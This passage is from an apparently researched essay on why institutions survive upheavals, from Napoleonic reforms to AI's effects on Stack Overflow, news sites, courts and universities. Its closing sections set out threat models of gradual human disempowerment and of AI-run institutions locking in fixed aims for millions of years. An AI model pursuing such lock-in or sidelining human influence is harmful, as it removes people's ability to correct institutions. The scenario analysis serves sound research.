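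| Hanover | 3 | Its old dynasty | Dropped in 1813 | Restored in 1815, ended in 1869 |
| Baden | 0 | Its existing dynasty | Adopted its own version in 1810 and kept it until 1900 | Ended in 1862 |

In the Rhineland, people who had gained status under French rule fought successfully to keep its civil and commercial codes. The returning dynasties in Brunswick and Hanover rolled back most of the reforms, because the old institutions supported their claim to rule. But the Rhineland also had far longer to get used to French law, so the comparison can't separate the effects of time and politics. The new ruler's policy also seems to have mattered. In Westphalia, Prussia dropped the French code but kept the guild reform, which matched what it had done in its eastern provinces in 1810.

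Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject 31 of the study's 57 reform dates. They treat equality before the law as having survived in Westphalia after 1815 because Prussia never restored the old legal order. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, reports instead that in nearly all of Prussia outside the Rhineland, landlords regained the power to judge their former serfs' civil disputes and kept it for decades. They disagree partly about whether a rule has survived if another law serves some of its purpose.

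Feudal privileges could also survive under the Napoleonic Code. According to Kopsidis and Bromley, nobles in the French satellite states used the code to redefine these privileges as private property. Napoleon encouraged this because he wanted the aristocracy's support. In southwest Germany the arrangement lasted until the revolution of 1848.

### Did the imposed reforms last long enough to matter?

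Acemoglu and Cantoni also asked whether the reforms made these territories richer. Because nobody recorded income, they used the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 instead. West of the river Elbe, where landlords had less power than in the east, this share was 8.1% in the occupied territories and 7.7% in the unoccupied ones in 1750. By 1900 the figures were 43.6% and 35.6%. The statistical model, which adjusts for lasting differences between territories, implies that 19 years of French rule added about 12 percentage points to this share by 1900.

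That estimate is very uncertain. Edwards recalculated its margin of error with a method suited to small samples and got a range from a loss of about 33 points to a gain of about 41. The occupied territories also differed in size and in how long the French stayed, so the 13 territories west of the Elbe provide less information than four comparable ones would.

The reforms may not have come much earlier in the occupied territories. In the original data, the average reform had been in force for 32 years by 1850 in occupied territories and 16 years in unoccupied territories west of the Elbe. With Kopsidis and Bromley's dates, the averages are 33 and 28.5 years. Kopsidis and Bromley credit much of Germany's later growth to coal mining, which grew quickly in several regions after 1840. Acemoglu and Cantoni had found that their own results changed little when they left out the Ruhr coalfield, but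 Germany had other coalfields.

Edwards adds that the Rhineland was ahead before the French came. It had a mechanized spinning mill by 1784, and its peasants already had nearly full rights over their farms. When he analyzed Prussia county by county and allowed for these older regional differences, French rule had no detectable effect. The economic benefit of the reforms is therefore unproven, and for most places a lasting effect seems unlikely. Only about 14% of the people in the 19 territories lived where the French stayed for more than six years. (Kopsidis and Bromley give 5%, but their own population figures imply 14%.)

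### When conquered states disappear and return

The same wars ended hundreds of small German states and self-governing cities, leaving fewer than 40. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, studied such endings worldwide since 1816. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, even if its laws and officials remain.

Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Military power was a poor predictor of which states survived. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* also considers whether disputes over territory could both place a state between rivals and lead to its conquest.

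Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared. Fazal's *State Death* attributes the rarity of conquest since 1945 to a norm against it, which the United States has promoted and enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, for example, an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's government within seven months. If Fazal is right, small states will stay safer than their history suggests only as long as powerful states keep defending the norm.

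Conquest also became easier to reverse as empires collapsed. *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* (Cederman and Girardin) reports that the number of states fell to about a third of its level a century earlier, then rose in the 1900s as empires broke up into many smaller states. Some of these states had existed before. Poland disappeared in 1795 and came back in 1918, after Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary all collapsed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost their independence in 1940 and regained it in 1991.

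Laws sometimes survived changes of regime. The French civil code reached central Poland in 1808 through a state that Napoleon had created. Parts of it stayed in force there under the Russian tsars, and then in independent Poland until the 1940s. In Latvia, Soviet law replaced the civil code of 1937 for half a century, but the country brought the code back in 1992 and 1993.

### Expropriation in Russia and China

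The day after they seized power in November 1917, the Bolsheviks abolished landlords' ownership of land without compensation. Over the next year they nationalized large-scale industry, took over buildings in the larger towns and abolished most inheritance. They also closed the existing courts, and by the end of 1918 they had forbidden judges to apply the old laws.

Some private law came back within five years of the Russian Revolution. After the economy collapsed, Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921. Traders needed contracts that courts would enforce, so the government issued a civil code that took effect in January 1923. Its drafters borrowed heavily from the German code and an unfinished tsarist one. Private ownership of land did not return, and Stalin ended most private business by the early 1930s.

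China's Communists abolished the laws of the defeated Nationalist government in 1949, including a civil code based largely on German and other European models. The Nationalists took the code with them to Taiwan, where it is still in force with many amendments. The code was no less workable on the mainland, but it survived only where the Nationalists kept power.

In mainland China, the new government took land from landlords and gave it to poorer peasants in the early 1950s. Officials and villagers killed hundreds of thousands of landlords, and possibly many more. By the end of 1956, the state had made most peasants give up their plots to collective farms and had taken control of most private industry.

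Authoritarian regimes born of violent social revolution tend to last. Poliscidata's *Revolution-Fueled Authoritarianism Outlives Non-Revolutionary Counterparts* summarizes research covering 1900 to 2015, in which such regimes typically survived for more than 50 years. In China, the Communist Party has outlasted the economic rules it fought a revolution to impose. It began allowing private business again in the late 1970s, gave private property constitutional protection in 2004 and adopted a full civil code in 2020, though land still belongs to the state or to collectives. In Russia, private ownership returned only as the Soviet state was breaking up.

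### Chinese families whose advantage returned

The Chinese revolution took the old elite's land, and from 1966 the Cultural Revolution also targeted their access to education. In *Persistence Through Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) tested whether these measures permanently removed the elite families' advantage.

During land reform, officials gave each rural family a class label, such as landlord, rich peasant or poor peasant. Decades later, people reported their family's label in a national survey, which let the researchers compare the grandchildren of landlords and rich peasants with the grandchildren of other families in the same county.

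China's revolution largely closed the gap between the old elite's families and others in the generation that grew up under Mao. But the old elite's grandchildren earned 17% more than their neighbors in the first version of the study and 16% more in a later version. The later version also found that they had about 11% more years of schooling. They were more likely to say that hard work leads to success, and less troubled by inequality.

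These families could not have inherited their grandparents' estates, so Alesina and colleagues point to what parents taught their children and to networks of relatives. Both became more valuable once China reopened its university entrance exams in 1977 and let people profit from their skills. The survey could not include families that the revolution wiped out or that fled abroad, so the results describe only elite families that stayed and survived, who may have been unusually adaptable.

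*Economic persistence despite adverse policies*, a study of Kyrgyzstan, found that the income, spending and assets of households in the 2010s were strongly correlated with the wealth of their ancestors' tribes in the early 1900s, despite seven decades of Soviet rule in between. The correlation remained strong after controlling for where each household lived.

### The problem of spatial correlation

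Studies that link present conditions to events long ago have a common statistical weakness. Nearby places tend to resemble each other in wealth, soil, religion and much else. If a researcher treats each place as a separate piece of evidence, two unrelated characteristics can seem closely linked. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argued that this problem could account for many of the findings in this research.

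Suppose a study covers 100 towns in ten valleys, and the towns within each valley are practically identical. The study in effect has ten observations, so its margin of error should be about √10, or 3.2, times as wide as the usual formula gives. A result that seems overwhelming at four standard errors from zero is then only about 1.3 from zero and could easily be due to chance.

Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical cause in each with spatial noise, which is random numbers generated so that nearby places have similar values. In most of the studies, the noise commonly explained the modern outcome better than the real historical variable. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable often seemed to explain that too. He recommended that researchers report such tests, along with a measure of how much their model's errors cluster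 on the map.

Defenders of this research reply that the problem is much smaller when a study compares close neighbors, since they share most of their geography. Newer methods, including one that Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson published in 2022, also give more trustworthy margins of error. A study that fails Kelly's test may still be correct, because failing shows only that its data aren't enough to distinguish a historical cause from a coincidence.

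The Chinese study largely avoids this criticism because it compares families within the same county. The German one is much more vulnerable because the occupied territories lay together in the west and northwest. When Acemoglu and Cantoni accounted for how far west each territory was, the estimated effect of French rule grew, but there were too few territories to rule out some other regional difference.

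### What made rules durable

New rulers usually kept the rules that were useful to them. Louis XVIII needed the support of people who had bought confiscated land, and Lenin needed trade to revive. East Germany's planners had little use for private factories, but they needed rules about rent and accidents. Usefulness also explains why a single government could borrow German contract law while refusing to restore private ownership of land. But usefulness is much easier to recognize afterward than to predict. In 1950 few people would have expected China's Communist Party to adopt a civil code that protects private property.

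Trained staff helped too, because a legal code is of little use without judges and lawyers who can apply it. West Germany rehired most of the judges who had served under the Nazis, which kept the civil law working but left many unpunished for what they had done. China, by contrast, purged judges trained under the Nationalists in 1952, closed its justice ministry in 1959 and did not reopen it until 1979. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on usefulness, since rulers who want to keep the old law also have a reason to keep the people who know it.

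Families passed on skills and attitudes even where the courts and the law had changed completely, but they seldom kept their property. When private ownership returned to Russia and China, most confiscated estates and factories did not go back to the families that had owned them. Whether private ownership would survive transformative AI as an institution is therefore a separate question from whether particular people's claims would survive. The Baltic states returned much of the property that Soviet governments had taken, but they regarded themselves as the same states that had existed before 1940, with the same obligations to their citizens.

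## Institutions already under pressure from AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so there are about four years of evidence on how capable AI affects institutions. In that time, people almost stopped posting new questions on one of the largest public knowledge sites, and many publishers lost readers who used to come from search engines. Courts and universities are finding some of their work harder to do well, but they remain open. The US government has shown that it can still make a leading AI company obey an order.

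### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them for free. Monthly new questions peaked at 207,169 in March 2014, then fell to 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026, according to figures from the site's public database in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT, and many users blame moderators who were quick to close beginners' questions. But the number of questions fell by about 7% a year between the 2014 peak and November 2022, and by about 71% a year after that. At the earlier rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

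These counts are approximate because the database leaves out deleted questions and a month's total can vary depending on when it is checked. For December 2025, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314 questions, while Cornelißen's later figure is 4,166. The overall pattern is the same with either figure.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing it with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect: its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two sites for mathematics questions. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to those sites. The version published in 2024 put the fall at 25% within six months. Another study, which made comparisons within Stack Overflow, found an average fall of 14%.

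Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that such comparisons can mistake an older trend for an effect of AI. They compared 26 advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities, where people mostly share projects and photos, over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the margin of error ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

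They then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect, and often found differences as large as those in the published studies. Communities for casual curiosity, for example, shrank by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's launch, but they had already been shrinking at about 18% a year.

This is a good reason to distrust the exact early estimates for Stack Overflow, but it can't explain what has happened since. An 18% annual decline would have cut the site's questions by only about half between November 2022 and September 2026, but they fell by 99%. The Reddit result also comes mainly from ChatGPT's first six months, when far fewer people used it.

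### What is left of Stack Overflow

Basic questions disappeared fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Over three years, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

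Han and colleagues conclude from these shares that complex knowledge persists, but the total number of questions has fallen sharply. If the same shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,000 in December 2025.

Studies disagree about who left. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found newer users left while experienced ones stayed. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found instead that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both could be true at different times, since experts have less reason to visit once few people ask questions.

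The company that runs Stack Overflow is trying to survive by changing its business. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a company executive argued that programmers were getting knowledge in a different way, and that people had mistaken this for the knowledge and the company disappearing. The company now sells businesses a system for organizing their internal knowledge, supplies data to AI developers, and is testing a site where AI agents exchange solutions. The old answers are still online, and question counts don't show how many people read them.

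Stack Overflow had almost none of the protections that helped older institutions last. No law required programmers to use it, and it awarded no qualification that employers demanded. Its contributors published their answers under licenses that allow reuse, so AI developers could train on much of what made the site valuable. In the fitness formula from organizational ecology, its competitors' appeal rose far more than its own. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

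### Search traffic and the press

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written answers placed above its search results. The best evidence of their effect comes from a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. PPC Land reports that when an overview appeared, clicks to outside websites fell by 39.8% and the number of searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. The participants didn't rate their searches as any better.

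That figure applies only to searches with an overview, so it doesn't mean that publishers lost 40% of their traffic. Direct measurements of traffic to news sites don't show the cause as clearly. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute published in January 2026. The comparison starts in the month of an American presidential election, which would have made the fall look larger in the United States.

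News may be less exposed than reference material. Opportunities to display ads fell at 69% of publishers in 2025, with the sharpest falls in health and education, according to figures from the advertising company Index Exchange reported by PPC Land. An AI summary can easily replace a page that defines a disease, but a summary of last night's council meeting depends on a reporter having attended it. This continued need for reporting does not protect the income that pays for it.

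Google says the remaining clicks are more valuable because the people who make them are more interested. The advertising company Teads did see higher revenue per page view across its publishers in 2025, but not enough to make up for a 10% to 15% fall in views.

A few organizations have closed. Overfishing.org, a noncommercial reference site, shut down after 21 years. The German publisher Bauer announced that it would close a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs in September 2026, and gave lost search clicks as one of three reasons. American newspapers lost most of their advertising before chatbots existed, and AI is making that problem worse.

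### Invented citations and more filings in court

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin started a public database of similar decisions worldwide, which had more than 500 entries by November 2025. The number is rising partly because more people use AI and partly because judges now check for invented citations. The database omits false citations that nobody noticed, but its total is small compared with the tens of millions of cases that courts in the United States alone receive each year.

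In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later told a senator that their staff had used AI. In Georgia, an appeals court threw out a divorce order because the trial judge had relied on cases that did not exist. Courts have a better chance than most organizations of catching such errors, because a losing party usually has a right to appeal and a lawyer with a reason to check the citations.

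AI also makes it cheaper to write a complaint. Lawyers and judges in the United States and Britain report more and longer filings from people who represent themselves. These accounts don't show how much of the increase AI caused, and some of the new cases may be good ones that people could not afford to bring before.

Even a modest increase in cases could matter, because the number of judges doesn't automatically rise to match. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and new filings rise from 1,000 to 1,100. Its backlog grows by 100 cases a year, so after five years a new case waits six months longer. The court would keep its legal monopoly but might become useless to someone who needs an urgent decision.

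### Coursework and enrollment

University students adopted AI quickly. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British research group, found that the share of undergraduates using generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025. These figures include students who asked AI for explanations as well as those who copied its text, so they do not measure cheating.

In a test at the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to online psychology exams on behalf of 33 invented students, without telling the markers. The markers failed to detect 94% of the AI-written answers and on average gave them higher marks than real students' answers. A degree based on unsupervised work is therefore much weaker evidence of what a graduate can do.

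AI can also interfere with learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who practiced without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam that both groups took unaided. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, which suggests that AI does not have to weaken teaching.

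American colleges had slightly more students in the fall of 2025 than a year earlier, though fewer were studying computer science, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects college enrollment records. Enrollment would respond slowly to AI because most students stay to finish degrees they began years before. The number of Americans finishing high school is also expected to fall for the rest of the decade, so a later decline in enrollment would not by itself show that AI had made degrees less attractive.

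Some universities have gone back to supervised, handwritten exams. These protect the value of a grade but test a narrower set of skills than a long research paper does. AI requires universities to change how every department teaches, which they have historically found much harder than adding subjects.

### The US government and Anthropic

States face a different kind of pressure because AI companies are building technology that governments want to control. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls (rules on sending sensitive technology abroad) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

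The episode is strong evidence that a government can still stop a leading AI company from selling its main product, at least for 19 days. It is weaker evidence that governments can control AI in general, because Anthropic has American offices and executives who must obey American law. A similar order could not have recalled a model that people around the world had already downloaded.

State power also held up better than the rules on how officials use it. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary system and said it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis argues that the government ended up with a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose how the system worked.

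### Do AI systems destroy institutions?

The broadest case that AI is fatal to institutions comes from two law professors at Boston University. Hartzog and Silbey, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the law, universities, the free press and democratic life. They blame the ordinary use of AI rather than its misuse. Their argument has five steps:

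1. Institutions last because people trust them and because they can adapt. Both depend on expertise, accountable decisions and relationships between people.
2. AI weakens expertise. When it is right, people stop practicing their skills, and when it is wrong, they spend their time correcting it.
3. AI takes over decisions that involve moral choices, and hides the reasons. People then can't challenge a rule or see that it needs to change.
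4. AI isolates people, because they turn to a machine instead of to colleagues, teachers and neighbors.
5. Institutions that rely on AI therefore become rigid and lose legitimacy, and such institutions "cannot survive".

The claim about expertise has the best support. Besides the Turkish experiment, a 2025 study of four Polish medical centers looked at doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths in the colon. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was not randomized, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

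Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI can only look backward and rarely produces original ideas. That claim is out of date, since AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics. But more capable AI may worsen the loss of human skill, because organizations will have more reason to give it work.

Hidden decisions have done serious harm. In the Netherlands, an automated system falsely accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, according to Hartzog and Silbey. People eventually challenged the decisions, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but this came years too late for many families. The case doesn't show that automation makes a public body impossible to correct, and the tax authority that ran the system still exists.

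In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

The evidence on isolation is mixed. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which 42% of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague saw that colleague as less trustworthy. In another survey, half of students said using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. These surveys measure how people feel, so they don't establish that people spend less time together. Stack Overflow fits well with the claim that AI isolates people, but Reddit's advice communities did not shrink in ChatGPT's first months. Ibrahim and Zaki also found no sign that AI-written comments were increasing faster in those communities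 than in hobby communities.

The last step is the weakest, because many institutions have survived for decades after becoming rigid or losing public trust, including the international organizations that Gray calls zombies. If the earlier steps are right, any institution with legal protection is more likely to survive in a weakened form than to disappear. A court that relied on AI badly would probably go on issuing binding judgments, but fewer people would respect them.

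Hartzog and Silbey argue that pressure to save time and money will defeat even good rules, such as keeping a named person responsible for every decision. They want outright bans on some uses, such as facial recognition surveillance. The court cases give their argument some support, since lawyers kept submitting invented citations long after the first fines made international news, even though they already had a duty to check them.

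"How AI Destroys Institutions" gives AI too much of the blame for political decisions. It treats the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, as a textbook example of AI causing "institutional rot". The team did use AI, but USAID lost its programs because elected officials wanted to end them, and they could have done that without AI.

### Munger on universities and Susskind on courts

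Munger, a political scientist, expects universities to survive AI in a changed form. He grants that a cynic might attribute their survival to protection from competitors and the status of a degree. He responds that societies normally decide whether to adopt a technology in this way, and that the process is rarely smooth. A better way to teach would still have to attract students and persuade employers to accept its graduates.

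Munger also thinks slowness will become more valuable as everything else speeds up. Universities have kept some surveys and economic datasets going for decades. Few companies have a reason to do this, and governments can cut such projects when the results are inconvenient. He worries most that professors will ban AI from research to protect their way of working, like dockworkers resisting new machinery. The stable enrollment figures are consistent with his prediction, but they cover only four years, the length of a single bachelor's degree. His argument is stronger on why universities would stay open than on why students would keep learning in them.

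The British legal scholar Richard Susskind thinks courts and lawyers need redesigning, not just new technology added to their existing procedures. He has made versions of this argument since *The Future of Law* (1996), and returned to it in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's interview for the book's 30th anniversary, *Redesigning 19th-Century Institutions for 21st-Century Problems* (2026). In *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), he asked whether a court is a place or a service. If it is a service, most people with a small dispute need a fair and affordable result, but not necessarily a courtroom hearing.

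Susskind's proposed online court would first help people understand their rights, then help them settle, and send only the remaining disputes to a judge. British Columbia has had something similar since 2016. Its Civil Resolution Tribunal, the one that ruled against Air Canada, handles small claims and disputes between apartment owners mostly online, and people can enforce its decisions like court orders.

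Susskind disagrees with Hartzog and Silbey mainly about whether human deliberation is part of what a court provides or only a means of providing it. The answer may depend on the case. Someone owed $500 may care mostly about a quick and correct decision, while someone facing ten years in prison may reasonably insist that a person hear the case and give reasons. The tribunal shows that a legal system can redesign its simpler work, but a legislature had to create the tribunal, and human members still decide its cases.

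### Early outcomes and a short record

These cases fall into different categories, and some organizations belong in a different one from the work they are known for.

| Case | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Small reference sites such as Overfishing.org | Some have ended |
| Stack Overflow's public question site | Hollow survival, close to disuse |
| The company behind Stack Overflow | Attempting reinvention |
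| News publishers | Most survive with less search traffic |
| Unsupervised coursework | Hollow survival where grades no longer show what students can do |
| Universities | Open, with slow changes to exams |
| Courts | Still functioning, with new errors and some adaptation |
| US government control over AI companies | Intact for companies within its reach |

The institutions that have fared worst are young, lack legal protection, and offered something AI now provides directly. This fits the earlier evidence on guilds and newspapers, but it may also reflect how quickly different institutions decline. A website can lose its users in months, while a university or court could decline for decades before anyone closed it.

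The four years since ChatGPT appeared are too short a period to learn much from the survival of a durable institution. An institution with a 1% yearly risk of ending has a 96% chance of lasting four years. If AI had tripled that risk from the start, the chance would still be about 89%. Even among 50 such institutions, that would mean about six expected closures instead of about two. Most of those four years also passed before AI systems could do a day's skilled work on their own.

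## Whether transformative AI would break the historical pattern

Historical survival rates are a guide to the future only if institutions continue to survive or end for much the same reasons as before. Every shock in the record, from the printing press to the Chinese revolution, left governments and companies dependent on large numbers of people. Transformative AI might remove that dependence. It might also let a government preserve its rules for far longer than any has so far. But if organizations adopt AI slowly enough, the old patterns could mostly hold.

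### If governments no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

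Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which a state depends on its people. First, it relies on their taxes. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, so the government gained when people were healthy, educated and employed. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. Second, it relies on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and may mutiny if the government mistreats the population they come from. Automated weapons and surveillance could remove that risk. Third, it relies on officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply rules. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might become too complex for people to challenge without help.

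The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its money from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Such a government can pay elites and the army to stay loyal, and it depends less on everyone else's consent.

This outcome could happen without anyone planning it, because a country that insisted on human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals, as might a company that insisted on human managers. Some remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them.

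In the milder version of this future, people might be richer and safer. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law was. This would be hollow survival, which a dataset of constitutions would not show. In the harsher version, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, or the state would treat them as a threat.

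Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion but worries more about the people who control AI than about AI itself. He calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. In his account, the industrial revolution avoided catastrophe partly because governments extended the vote and built welfare states to head off revolution. If AI and robots could do the work and fight the wars, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho proposes using competition policy to limit how much of the economy any company controls, and choosing some legislators by lot.

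One reply is that people can keep political power without being economically necessary. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but politicians are wary of cutting pensions because retired people vote. Norway has stayed democratic since a large oil field was discovered off its coast in 1969. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study of countries over many decades that found no general tendency for oil wealth to produce dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when the oil money arrived, so strong institutions may be able to withstand a new source of income that would corrupt weak ones.

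These examples are only partly reassuring, because Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and retired people have working relatives who expect pensions of their own. A commenter on the essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* says that groups that kept their political power after losing all their economic power seem rare or nonexistent, and points to the European aristocracy. The House of Lords fits this pattern, since it lost its veto after land stopped being the main source of British wealth.

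*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. That assumption is easier to defend now than when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but their argument holds only if AI replaces soldiers, police and officials as well as programmers. Even then, governments would have little reason to abolish parliaments and courts, which are cheap to run and make a government look legitimate. Many authoritarian governments already hold elections for that reason. The argument therefore predicts much more clearly that institutions will lose their function than that they will close.

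### Institutions that could last almost forever

AI could also make some institutions far more durable. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue fixed aims for millions of years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a risk of ending of about one in 1.4 million each year. The estimated yearly risk for empires was about one in 300, nearly 5,000 times higher.

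The proposed mechanism has four parts:

1. *Recording the aims in detail.* A written constitution can't answer questions that its authors never considered. An AI system that had learned the founders' views thoroughly could. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to decide constitutional cases.
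2. *Storing the record without errors.* The institution would keep copies in many places and correct any copy that differed from the majority.
3. *Replacing officials with AI systems.* Human officials have ambitions of their own, and they die. AI systems built to pursue the institution's aims could do all the work it needs to survive.
4. *Checking for drift.* AI systems may change as they learn. The institution could reload an original copy to judge important decisions, or reset working systems to an earlier state.

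Copying works because the chance of error falls quickly as copies are added. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage before the next check, independently of the others. The chance that most copies are damaged is then about one in 3,400 with three copies and about one in 100,000 with five.

An institution would also have to avoid the events that ended earlier ones. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that favor different values, and revolts that soldiers join or fail to stop. AI soldiers and officials would reduce the risk of such revolts, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Leaders' deaths may matter less than expected, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

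The conditions are demanding. Someone would have to work out how to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen aims, which nobody can yet do. The institution would also need military and economic dominance, either because it defeated its rivals or because most major powers agreed to create it. Voting among copies removes only independent errors, so copies that all had the same flaw would agree on the same wrong answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the copies different experiences. In the extreme case, the institution could stop technological and philosophical progress altogether, so that it never faced a question its founders' values couldn't settle.

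Finnveden and colleagues stress that they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier argued that lock-in could happen this century, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case for it was "pretty hand-wavy".

The historical evidence also counts against lock-in while several powers compete. National constitutions lasted longest when they were easy to amend, which let them adjust to changes they couldn't prevent. An institution with fixed aims could avoid the need to adjust only if it controlled nearly everything around it. Until one power or alliance has that much control, rigidity probably endangers an institution's survival.

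A weaker form of lock-in could arrive much sooner. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents detect and punish even the smallest offenses. Reformers have often broken a law to change it, as Black students did in 1960 when they sat at segregated lunch counters in the American South. Perfect enforcement could stop such protests before they attracted support, so a law could last much longer than the public wanted. It would also give great power to whoever controlled the agents, whether a government or an AI company.

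### How quickly organizations adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much more continuity with the past. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They separate inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and changing laws and organizations to use them well. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so faster invention doesn't remove later delays.

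Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that people who have access to a tool may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

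Recent evidence on adoption gives their view some support. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 88% of organizations used AI in 2025, though an organization can count as a user without having changed how it works. Hindustan Times' *Why AI is transforming work faster than it is transforming business* (2026) reports that AI helps employees work faster but doesn't automatically improve a company's performance. According to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026), the head of India's technology industry association thinks companies would need five to ten years to put existing AI to use even if AI stopped improving now.

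Reorganization accounts for part of the delay. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a "J-curve", in which productivity often dips after a new technology arrives because companies must invest in it and reorganize their work before they benefit. Unreliable AI agents may be another cause. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. If an agent handles nine out of ten benefit claims correctly but nobody can tell which one is wrong, an official still has to check all ten.

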